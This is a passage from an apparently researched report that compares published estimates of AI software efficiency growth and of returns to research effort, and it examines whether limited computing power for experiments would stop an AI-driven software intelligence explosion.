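Much of the spread comes from what each study holds fixed. Ho's method and the GPT-2 comparison fix a target and measure how cheaply a later model reaches it. They leave out software that makes a new ability possible, since no earlier model had that ability to compare against. Studies of rising capability have to separate the effect of software from that of bigger training runs, and this makes their estimates much less certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who study the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, use a rate of 1.27 log points a year for software, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

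Catching up is also faster than leading. The first developer to reach a level of ability has to discover how, while those who follow can copy published methods or train on the leader's output. Phi 4 matched GPT-4o's science score at about a sixtieth of the token price within seven months, but this doesn't mean the leading companies' own software improved sixtyfold. Catch-up gains still count for the loop, because a company could shrink its own first AI researcher in the same way. They may not last, though, if the large early savings come from removing waste that exists only because a model is new.

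Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. A company that always used its best model could therefore run fewer copies each year on the same chips.

Many of the training figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and give the finished model tools. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points to an experiment in which one reinforcement-learning method produced more than twice the gain of another for the same proportional increase in computation. This kind of progress isn't captured by measuring how much computation a model needs to learn to predict text as well as GPT-2.

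The table puts the main rates into the same units. The conversions to halving times are original arithmetic.

| What fell | Period | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Time to halve | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a fixed science score, efficient open-weight models, net of chips | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 3.2 | 7 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Token price of GPT-4's science score | 2023–2024 | 3.7 | 40 | 2 months | Epoch AI |
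| Token price of a given capability, whole market | 2025–2026 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 16 months | Zhu |
| Training computation for a fixed language performance | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 8 months | Ho and colleagues |
| Training computation to match GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 9 months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training computation, gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 8 years | Gundlach's second paper |

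The ideal way to work out how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run would be to measure the computation a company's own systems need to finish research of a given quality, including tools and lengthy reasoning. No published series measures this. The first row comes closest, because it includes every token a model uses to reach a score and removes at least some of the effect of chips and profits. But answering science questions isn't research, and the distillation problem means the rate on fixed hardware could be much lower.

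Tadepalli averages these estimates, giving the inference figure half the weight and splitting the rest equally among Ho's estimate, the image-recognition estimate and the one for gains that don't depend on scale. The result is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, with a range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Leaving out the very low scale-independent figure and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the average to 1.08 log points. The choice matters because his central estimate of r is close to 1, and because in his simulations this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all his other inputs together.

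## What past software progress says about the returns

Estimating r requires the growth rates of both software efficiency and research effort over the same years. Nobody records research effort directly, so researchers have to pick something to count, such as employees, authors, papers or experiments. That choice can determine whether the estimate of r is above or below 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

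The simplest estimate assumes a steady path, on which efficiency and effort each grow at a constant rate. Under Jones's law, efficiency then grows r times as fast as effort, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of effort)

OpenAI's recent growth shows how much r depends on the measure of research effort. Suppose language-model software improves by 1.1 log points a year, or threefold, which is close to what the training studies found. Epoch AI estimates that from 2022 to 2025 OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and its spending on computing power by about 1.3. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.3, and dividing it by computing growth gives 0.85. If effort is a weighted average of the two, with two-thirds of the weight on computing, it grew by 1.15 log points a year and r is 0.96.

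The two-thirds weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Research computing cost about $1 billion and salaries $700 million, a computing share of 59%, and a fuller accounting raises the share to about 75%. Economists often use spending shares as weights because, in theory, a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Raising the weight from 59% to 75% lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93. The efficiency figure matters more, since r would be 0.80 with Tadepalli's average of 0.92 log points and 1.10 with the 1.27 from the study of task lengths.

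The formula also fails when growth isn't steady. If a field's staff stays the same size while its software improves a little more slowly each year, effort grows at 0%. The division then gives an infinite r, even if the true value is 0.5, because it credits growth in effort with progress that the existing staff would have made anyway. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that the formula works well when effort rises steadily and λ is large, but can be badly misleading when λ is small. Their paper, the basis for the Epoch AI article cited earlier, is the main attempt to improve on the formula, and its best example is a chess program.

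### A chess engine with a daily record

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that volunteers have improved continuously since before 2013. Contributors propose small changes to the code, and a shared platform, Fishtest, tests whether each one makes the program play better. Fishtest publishes the number of tests it completes each day, which provides an unusually detailed record of research effort over time.

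Erdil and colleagues based their measure of output on the Elo rating of the chess engine Stockfish, which reflects its playing strength. A chess engine also plays better with more computing time, so they could convert a gain in rating into the extra computation that would have produced it. They treated 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computation, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. This kind of efficiency is the right one for the loop because it concerns the computation needed to run the program.

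Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted Jones's law to the whole record, choosing the values of λ and β that made the observed history most probable. They allowed for random noise and for occasional jumps, because the engine improved abruptly in 2020 when developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

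The two answers differ by a factor of three because Stockfish was far from a steady growth path. With r at 0.83 and tests growing 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year. On this reading, most of the engine's actual growth came from early gains that were running out, or from lucky breaks like the one in 2020.

An r of 0.83 is little more than one standard error below 1, so these data don't rule out acceleration. The implied slowdown would also be modest. With these exponents, each doubling of efficiency takes about 6% longer than the last, so ten doublings take 13 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times at a constant pace.

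It is less certain that the tests drove the progress than the small standard error suggests. Erdil and colleagues could reject a version of their model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0), with a p-value of 0.004. They also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the record and predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with effort, which they consider a slight advantage. Causation might also run the other way, since contributors may submit more patches when the engine looks easy to improve. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing, but they couldn't find a convincing candidate.

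Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than any other because its data are the best, and reads it as weak evidence against a runaway loop. The estimate covers only chess, though, and its effort series counts experiments rather than people. Each experiment uses computing time, so AI contributors with a fixed stock of chips couldn't run more experiments just by having more ideas.

### One growth rate per field

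Elsewhere in software, researchers usually have a single average rate of improvement over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues collected four of these:

- the computation needed to train image-recognition systems (computer vision), which halved every 9 months from 2012 to 2022
- the amount of practice a game-playing system needs in reinforcement learning, which halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019
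- the speed of SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, which doubled every 2 years from 1997 to 2018
- the speed of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, which rose ninefold in 20 years

For effort they counted the different authors who had published on each subject, using a database of academic papers.

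One growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so the estimates use Bayesian inference. The starting assumptions about both exponents were very broad, giving r an even chance of being above or below 1 and a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. Updating these assumptions on the one observed rate gave median values of r of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming.

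All four medians are above 1, but none is statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's summary. The 90% range includes 1 for three of the fields, while for SAT solvers it runs from 1.3 to 6.9. However, the output figure for SAT solvers, a two-year doubling, is the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred it by combining the two-year doubling in hardware with another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

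The method adds less to simple division than its complexity suggests. Its medians stay fairly close to the plain ratios of 1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51 because the starting assumptions treat steady growth in both series as the typical case. For computer vision, the median and the ratio are almost identical. A single observation is not enough to check whether Jones's law fits the field. The individual exponents are also nearly unknown. The median λ for computer vision is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but its 90% range runs from 0.3 to 6.

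The plain ratios imply that the number of computer-vision authors nearly doubled every year, while the number of SAT-solver authors grew by about 9% a year. A young field starts with almost nobody, so its headcount multiplies quickly. The computer-vision count covers only papers that also involve deep learning, the use of large neural networks, which was new to the field in 2012. Counting everyone who worked on computer vision would presumably give slower growth in effort, and so a higher r. Erdil and colleagues have no way to choose between a narrow count and a broad one.

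### The whole economy

The same method gives a much lower figure for the economy as a whole. In a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States. They measured efficiency by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to Erdil and colleagues, it grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew 5.15% a year. If AI software had returns this low, the loop would stall almost at once. With λ at 1, as Bloom's group assumed, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before.

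Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data and got a slightly lower r of 0.25. They also found that the data barely support any conclusion about research effort. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose smoothly for seven decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. By a standard rule of thumb, a correlation that high makes the 66 yearly observations worth only about three for separating λ from β. A model in which research effort has no effect on productivity fits nearly as well, and a statistical test can't reject it (p = 0.13).

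This casts doubt on the 0.32. It also casts doubt on the whole approach, because the economy has far more data than any field of software except chess. Part of the trouble is the measure of effort. Bloom's group estimated the number of researchers by dividing American investment in intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which is a loose proxy for the work that makes an economy more productive. The group also had to drop cases where it couldn't match effort to results. For instance, the price of light has fallen enormously, but the research behind the fall includes work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and nobody knew how to add it up.

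Software seems to yield more per unit of effort than the economy as a whole, since even the chess figure is more than twice Bloom's. Computer chips yield even more. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) cite Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They think both figures are somewhat too high, because some of the gains attributed to research came from factories gaining experience and growing larger.

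### How Eth and Davidson arrive at 1 to 4

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They start from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4, which they consider the most relevant of the five software estimates, and also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on very large problems. Programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold from 1970 to 2014 and computer-science degrees 20- to 25-fold, which they round to 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

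Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this figure, with good reason. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the 28% is a fragile median. They report that close to half of the algorithm classes hardly improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter did so in under a year. The median is therefore at the edge of the group that hardly improved, and a slightly different sample could have put it, and r, near zero.

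Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward for two reasons. Vision researchers measured how efficiently a system can be trained, which leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. Anthropic had informally estimated that these later improvements were worth about as much as tripling computing power each year, roughly the same as the gain from better training algorithms. Because the two gains multiply, Eth and Davidson allow up to a doubling of r. They allow up to another doubling because software also makes models more capable, and efficiency measures miss much of that.

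The adjustment for work after training is sound only if effort on that work grew no faster than effort in the rest of the field. That seems unlikely, because the speciality barely existed before large language models. If its workforce grew much faster, r for that part of the field is lower than the size of the gains suggests.

The starting figure of 1.4 is for training, but the loop depends on the cost of running a model. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this mismatch and respond with OpenAI's measurements of image recognition. The computation needed to run these systems at a fixed level of performance halved every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, and the computation to train them halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. The two kinds of efficiency therefore improved at similar rates, but both rates are much slower than the 9-month halving behind the estimate of 1.4. If the number of vision authors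 grew at the same pace in both periods, replacing 9 months with 15 reduces the plain ratio from 1.45 to 0.87.

In a separate estimate, Davidson did make a correction of this kind, multiplying his figure by 9/16, which lowered it from 3 to about 1.7. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, while the 9-month rate also reflects improvements researchers found as they moved to larger training runs. Each new scale of hardware may offer easy improvements that nobody had looked for, because nobody had computers that large. AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't have that source of gains.

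Davidson arrived at the 3 by doubling the original 1.4 to allow for capability, raising it to 4 for improvements after training, and then lowering it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing. After the hardware correction, he subtracted another 0.5 because he expected returns to have diminished further by the time AI can do the research. This gave 1.2, which is also the median that Davidson and Houlden use in their simulations.

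The hardware correction alone would lower r from the original 1.4 to about 0.8, so in this chain of reasoning r is above 1 only because of the upward adjustments. The largest of these is for capability. Davidson estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. He based this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of differences in human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Neither source involved AI systems doing research. A reader who accepts Tadepalli's objection that no number of weak researchers adds up to a strong one has little reason to trust this estimate.

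### Language models

Epoch AI later applied the Bayesian method to language models, the technology that matters most here, using published papers to measure effort. It obtained a median r of 1.89, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. When it also used papers for computer vision, the median was 1.26, somewhat below the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues obtained by counting authors.

The figure of 0.96 from OpenAI's own growth weakens the evidence from the 1.89. Both describe progress in language models over broadly the same era, but they measure research effort differently. The 1.89 comes from dividing progress by the growth in papers on language processing, and the 0.96 from dividing it by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power, which was much faster. The same history therefore supports either a loop that accelerates or one that very slowly loses speed, depending on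 whose effort produced the progress.

| Field | What improved | Effort measured by | Central r | Uncertainty | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish | Cost of running | Tests of patches | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Cost of training | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
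| SAT solvers | Cost of running | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Cost of running | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Cost of training | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Epoch AI, later estimate |
| Language models | Cost of training | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Epoch AI, later estimate |
| Language models | Cost of training | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | Not estimated | Epoch AI's growth rates |
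| AI software, including capability | All gains | Researchers | 1 to 4 | "High uncertainty" | Eth and Davidson |
| US economy | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | Weakly identified | Bloom and co-authors |

The 90% ranges in the table understate the uncertainty because each is calculated as if its measure of effort were correct and Jones's law were true. The estimates of 1.89 and 0.96 differ because they use different measures, and no single range accounts for that. Tadepalli's model, which separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't, has a central estimate of 1.07, which is still close to the threshold.

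### Three series that nobody has

An ideal estimate of r would need the quality-adjusted amount of research behind language models, the computing power used in that research, and a detailed record of software efficiency. All three are missing, and the gaps bias r in different directions.

Headcount doesn't capture changes in researchers' average ability. A company that triples its staff in a year can't keep hiring people as good as its first hundred. If average ability falls, real effort grows more slowly than headcount, and dividing by headcount gives too low an estimate of r. Spending can also overstate growth in effort, because a rush to hire researchers raises their pay, so doubling spending less than doubles the work done.

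Counting research effort in only one field or company misses ideas that come from elsewhere. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which came from computer vision. OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work that OpenAI's budget doesn't cover. Effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including academic work would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. How much to include is a judgement call, because most computer vision papers have no bearing on language models, and methods that academics test on small systems may not work at the scale of the leading companies.

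Leaving out computing power biases r the other way, upward. Every estimate in the table that uses authors or papers covers a period when researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. If those experiments produced part of the progress, the estimates overstate the returns to researchers' work. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which would make sense if new hardware lets researchers find new software. Adding computing power to the measure of effort, as in the OpenAI example, corrects the estimate of r for the past, but the returns to AI labour could fall well below even the corrected figure when computing power stops growing.

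For most fields, the only figure for output is an average over many years. Using it requires assuming that progress was steady, and it may not have been. Progress may have sped up in late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. If so, an average that ends before then is too low for the period since, and an average that covers both periods describes neither well.

Even with better data, Jones's law might not hold for the loop. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in the loop, effort could grow a thousandfold within a few years. Taken literally, the law sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so a large enough workforce would make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real research has steps that must happen in sequence, and experiments take time to finish. The economist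 Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the law in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can contribute. This removes the absurd result but makes the parameters even harder to estimate.

### What experiments could add

Epoch AI concludes that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that the next step is to run experiments. The case for this is strong because staff, computing power and software quality all rose together in the historical record, so no statistical method can reliably separate their effects. In an experiment, researchers can hold one of them constant.

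One proposal is to give AI researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the computing power make nearly as much progress, then a shortage of chips for experiments matters less, and more of the past progress came from researchers' work. Randomising also deals with the tendency of effort to flow towards whatever looks promising, a problem Erdil and colleagues couldn't solve for chess.

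A related proposal is to test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs also do well in large ones. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run many small experiments but few large ones, so they would depend on small-scale results holding at larger scale.

Epoch AI also wants to know how much of the measured progress in software comes from better data. Existing studies infer progress from published systems that differ in many ways at once. A team could separate the effects of algorithms and data by training old and new algorithms on the same data, then training one algorithm on old and new data. If most of the gain comes from better data, Epoch AI would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems can also improve data by filtering it, checking it and writing new practice problems.

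Testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford, and they have little reason to publish the result. These experiments are also too short to measure β, because they last weeks and ideas run out over years. Researchers could still use them to determine which measure of effort belongs in the historical estimates, and that alone would remove much of the gap between 0.96 and 1.89.

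λ for AI researchers can't be estimated from the historical data, because every series in the table records the work of people. However, that exponent might be the easiest to measure directly. A company could set ten, a hundred and a thousand copies of the same model to work on the same research problem, with the same computing power for experiments, and compare how far each group gets.

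## Whether limited computing power for experiments stops the loop

The historical estimates of r come from years in which AI companies bought more computing power as they hired more people. In the loop, the number of AI researchers rises while the stock of chips stays the same, and those chips are used to run both the AI researchers and the experiments that test ideas.

Machine learning depends heavily on experiments because researchers usually can't work out in advance whether a change to a network will help. They train one network with the change and one without it, then compare the results. When the company with 1,000 AI researchers grows to 10,000, it has no more chips for experiments, so each researcher's share falls to a tenth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as the best objection to a runaway loop. Planning experiments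 more carefully can only remove waste. If each new idea also takes more experiments to find than the last, progress on fixed chips slows once the waste is gone, however many researchers there are.

### How well thinking replaces computing

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

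E is the research effort in Jones's law, L is research labour (by people or AI), K is the computing power available for experiments, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. The scarcer input limits the total when σ is below 1, but enough of one input makes up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Davidson and Houlden assumed this case, with equal weights for labour and experiments. Extra labour then always raises effort, but doubling it alone multiplies effort by only 1.41.

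The table shows an example in which computing has half the weight, both inputs start at the same level, and only labour grows.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, an infinite supply of AI researchers only doubles research effort. At σ = 0.8, the limit is 16 times. If λ is 0.6, duplicated work among researchers would reduce the resulting gain in speed to about 5 times. The limit on effort also depends on the weight on computing. At σ = 0.8, it rises to 39 times with a weight of 0.4 and falls to 5 times with a weight of two-thirds.

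The rows for 0.8 and 1 differ little after a tenfold rise in labour but a lot after a millionfold rise, so data from a period when labour grew modestly relative to computing can't easily distinguish the two values.

The formula also implies that a loop that starts by accelerating speeds up only until efficiency has risen by a factor of (r − 1)^(σ/(1−σ)), and then begins to slow. Here r is the return to labour and experiments together. This is the report's own calculation, again with equal weights. With an r of 2.4, the value behind Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, growth starts to slow after a 3.8-fold gain at σ = 0.8 and after a 21-fold gain at σ = 0.9. If r is 2 or less, the loop never accelerates.

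Epoch AI has used this kind of reasoning to argue against the loop. Its argument, as quoted by Forethought, takes a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing and concludes that acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but the expression above leads to the same conclusion for any r below about 3.7.

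Factories are a weak guide to AI research, though. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87, but the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data often varies only about twofold. The loop could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run figure, close to 1, might apply almost at once.

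### What four companies' budgets imply

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu try to measure σ for AI research itself. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024.

They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. A company minimizing its research costs will use more computing per employee. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much, and computing's share of the budget stays the same. That share grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1. So σ is the slope of the line relating computing per employee to the relative price of labour, with both on logarithmic scales.

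The first version of the analysis measures experiments by the amount of computation. It gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if computation were replacing researchers.

The second version uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. Software improvements don't raise that number, because they make the experiments and the large run more efficient in the same proportion. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing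 without extra experiments.

The two versions reach opposite conclusions because they count different things as an experiment. A unit of computation got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. That growing share makes computing look like a substitute for labour if its price fell, but like something the companies can't do without if its price rose.

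Each result has a clear implication for the loop. In the notation of Jones's law, an explosion on fixed chips requires

- r > 1 if σ is above 1
- (1 − γ) × r > 1 if σ is exactly 1
- β < 0 if σ is below 1

The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. An ordinary human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So with the estimate of 2.58, whether an explosion happens depends on r, while with an estimate near zero an explosion is very unlikely.

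The data are too poor to choose between the two versions. No company publishes how much computing it uses for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company in every year. In the second version this fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second version also controls for training computing, so the same series is on both sides of the equation, and most of what remains to be explained is headcount, which includes salespeople and administrators. The paper reports only 27 observations, though the years it lists for the four companies add up to 25.

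Separate evidence points against a low σ for raw computation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that the formula treats the two inputs alike, so if σ were low, extra computing without extra labour would soon stop helping too. The computing used to train AI systems has risen roughly ten-millionfold since the early 2010s. Suppose research labour rose a thousandfold over the same years and the two inputs began in balance. At σ = 0.8, 1% more computing would now add only 0.09% to research effort, and at σ = 0.5 about 0.0001%. Companies wouldn't put most of their research money into an input that did so little. The argument doesn't work against the second version, because the number of near-full-size experiments hasn't grown like that, so the disagreement is mostly about which experiments matter.

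### Better software arrived with bigger computers

Epoch AI cautions against treating its own estimates of r as strong evidence for a software-only explosion, because hardware and software progress have historically been linked, and some of the measured software progress may be due to hardware. It considers explosive growth much easier to reach with hardware and software together than with software alone.

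*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The team trained small versions of the transformer and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, and measured the computation each needed to predict text to a given accuracy. At an easy level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At a harder level, which takes larger training runs, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the scale of training in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the ratio is about 77.

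Most other innovations the team tested, such as new ways of telling the network where each word stands in a sentence, saved less than a factor of two. They saved about the same proportion at every scale the team tried. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's at small scale, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the innovations gave 7.9-fold.

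The other large gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, a group at OpenAI published advice on how to divide a training budget between a bigger network and more data. In 2022, a DeepMind group showed that this advice gave too little weight to data. The two methods perform about equally in small training runs, but the newer one does better in large ones.

The latest version of the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, about half the figure in an earlier version. The transformer and the corrected recipe supply 88% of that gain, measured in doublings. This share depends on extrapolating from networks with at most 29 million adjustable numbers to ones many thousands of times larger. The share may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a network for each token, gives a twofold gain at every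 scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both increasing with scale.

Forethought uses the earlier version of the results to estimate how training efficiency would have changed if training runs had never grown. Between 2017 and 2025, with growing runs, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With runs fixed at a billion billion calculations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Efficiency would have grown about half as fast for the same growth in effort, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, would also halve. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to just under 1. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single invention, the transformer.

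However, this evidence also makes the past a poorer guide. Companies in the loop would start with far more computing power than anyone had in 2017, and methods that pay off only at that scale might still be undiscovered. Gains that grow with scale are also easier to notice, since a researcher can overlook a 5% improvement but not a tenfold one. Forethought concludes that the finding could raise or lower an estimate of progress on fixed chips. The case for lowering it is better supported, because it rests on measured gains, while the case for raising it depends on ideas nobody has found yet.

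All of this concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning has contributed much of the recent progress, and nobody has measured how its gains change with scale.

### Dividing the credit between people and chips

Greenblatt tried to separate the contributions of labour and hardware to progress in language-model software. He estimated that software efficiency was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and the hardware available for research about 4-fold. He estimated that the research staff was growing about twofold after allowing for falling average ability, or 1.6-fold after also allowing for duplicated work.

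To weigh the two inputs, he asked how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of their computing power. Based on poll answers and his own guesses, he settled on 2.5 times slower. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this implies a weight of 0.4 on computing power and leaves 0.6 for labour.

Total effort then grew about 2.3-fold a year. If software improved 3.5-fold, the return to labour and hardware together is 1.5. With fixed hardware, only labour grows, so the return falls to 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Greenblatt initially made an error in this last step and accepted another forum user's correction.

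The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 3 times slower rather than 2.5 times, the return drops to 0.72. If doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, as Davidson estimates, the return rises to 1.8. Greenblatt put roughly even odds on the loop raising efficiency at least 500-fold beyond the existing trend, and raised this to about 60% after discussing these numbers with others.

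Estimates based on company budgets are much less favourable. The earlier estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's growth put two-thirds of the weight on computing. If the number of chips stops growing, only the remaining third counts, and the return to labour is 0.32. Budget shares can be a poor measure of contributions at a company growing as fast as OpenAI, but researchers may also underestimate how much they rely on their chips. Much of the disagreement about the loop is over whether computing's weight is nearer 0.4 or 0.67.

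### Cheaper experiments

These calculations assume that a fixed stock of chips runs a fixed number of experiments. Forethought disputes this, since a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments that reach the same level of ability. Both inputs would then rise with software efficiency. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever σ is, so acceleration would again require only r > 1. With OpenAI's figures, the return would again be 0.96.

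The sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training run matter. Forethought answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Software still kept improving, which is good evidence against the estimate of σ near zero. Conditions in the loop would be slightly better than in the past. With a fixed supply of chips, the largest training run couldn't keep growing, so the number of near-full-size experiments would stay constant instead of falling.

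Experiments probably get cheaper, but more slowly than AI researchers do. Greenblatt expects experiments that use an existing model to get cheaper at the same rate as running AI researchers, and experiments that train a new model from scratch to lag behind. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues support the second prediction. They find that all the known innovations together reduced the computing power needed for small training runs by less than a factor of 100, compared with 22,000 in the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023. That is less than half as many doublings in efficiency.

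A lag of that size could substantially raise the r that the loop needs to keep accelerating. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit the rate of progress. If each doubling of software efficiency also yields only half a doubling in the number of useful experiments, then by this report's calculation the loop keeps accelerating only if r is above 2. More generally, r multiplied by the fraction of the gain that reaches experiments has to be above 1. The loop can therefore keep accelerating even if efficiency gains add experiments more slowly than they add AI researchers, but r has to be high enough to make up the difference.

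### Small experiments in place of large ones

Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computation. If that works in general, a company could run a thousand times as many informative experiments on the same chips.

A fixed saving like this doesn't change whether the loop accelerates, because in Whitfill and Wu's model it multiplies the number of experiments only once and doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. To change that, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller experiments, learning from a ten-thousandth of the computation, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

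The two scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified show that extrapolating from small experiments can succeed or fail. The transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny experiments, and its lead grew smoothly enough with scale for the team to extrapolate to much larger runs. A company with few chips could have found the transformer in the same way. But small experiments also produced the faulty advice about network size and data. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models OpenAI tested, and the advice went uncorrected for about two years, until DeepMind tested larger models. A more careful analysis of the small runs might have caught some of the errors. Automated researchers could probably do better than people did in 2020, but they would still need some large experiments to learn which small ones to trust.

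### Better choice of experiments

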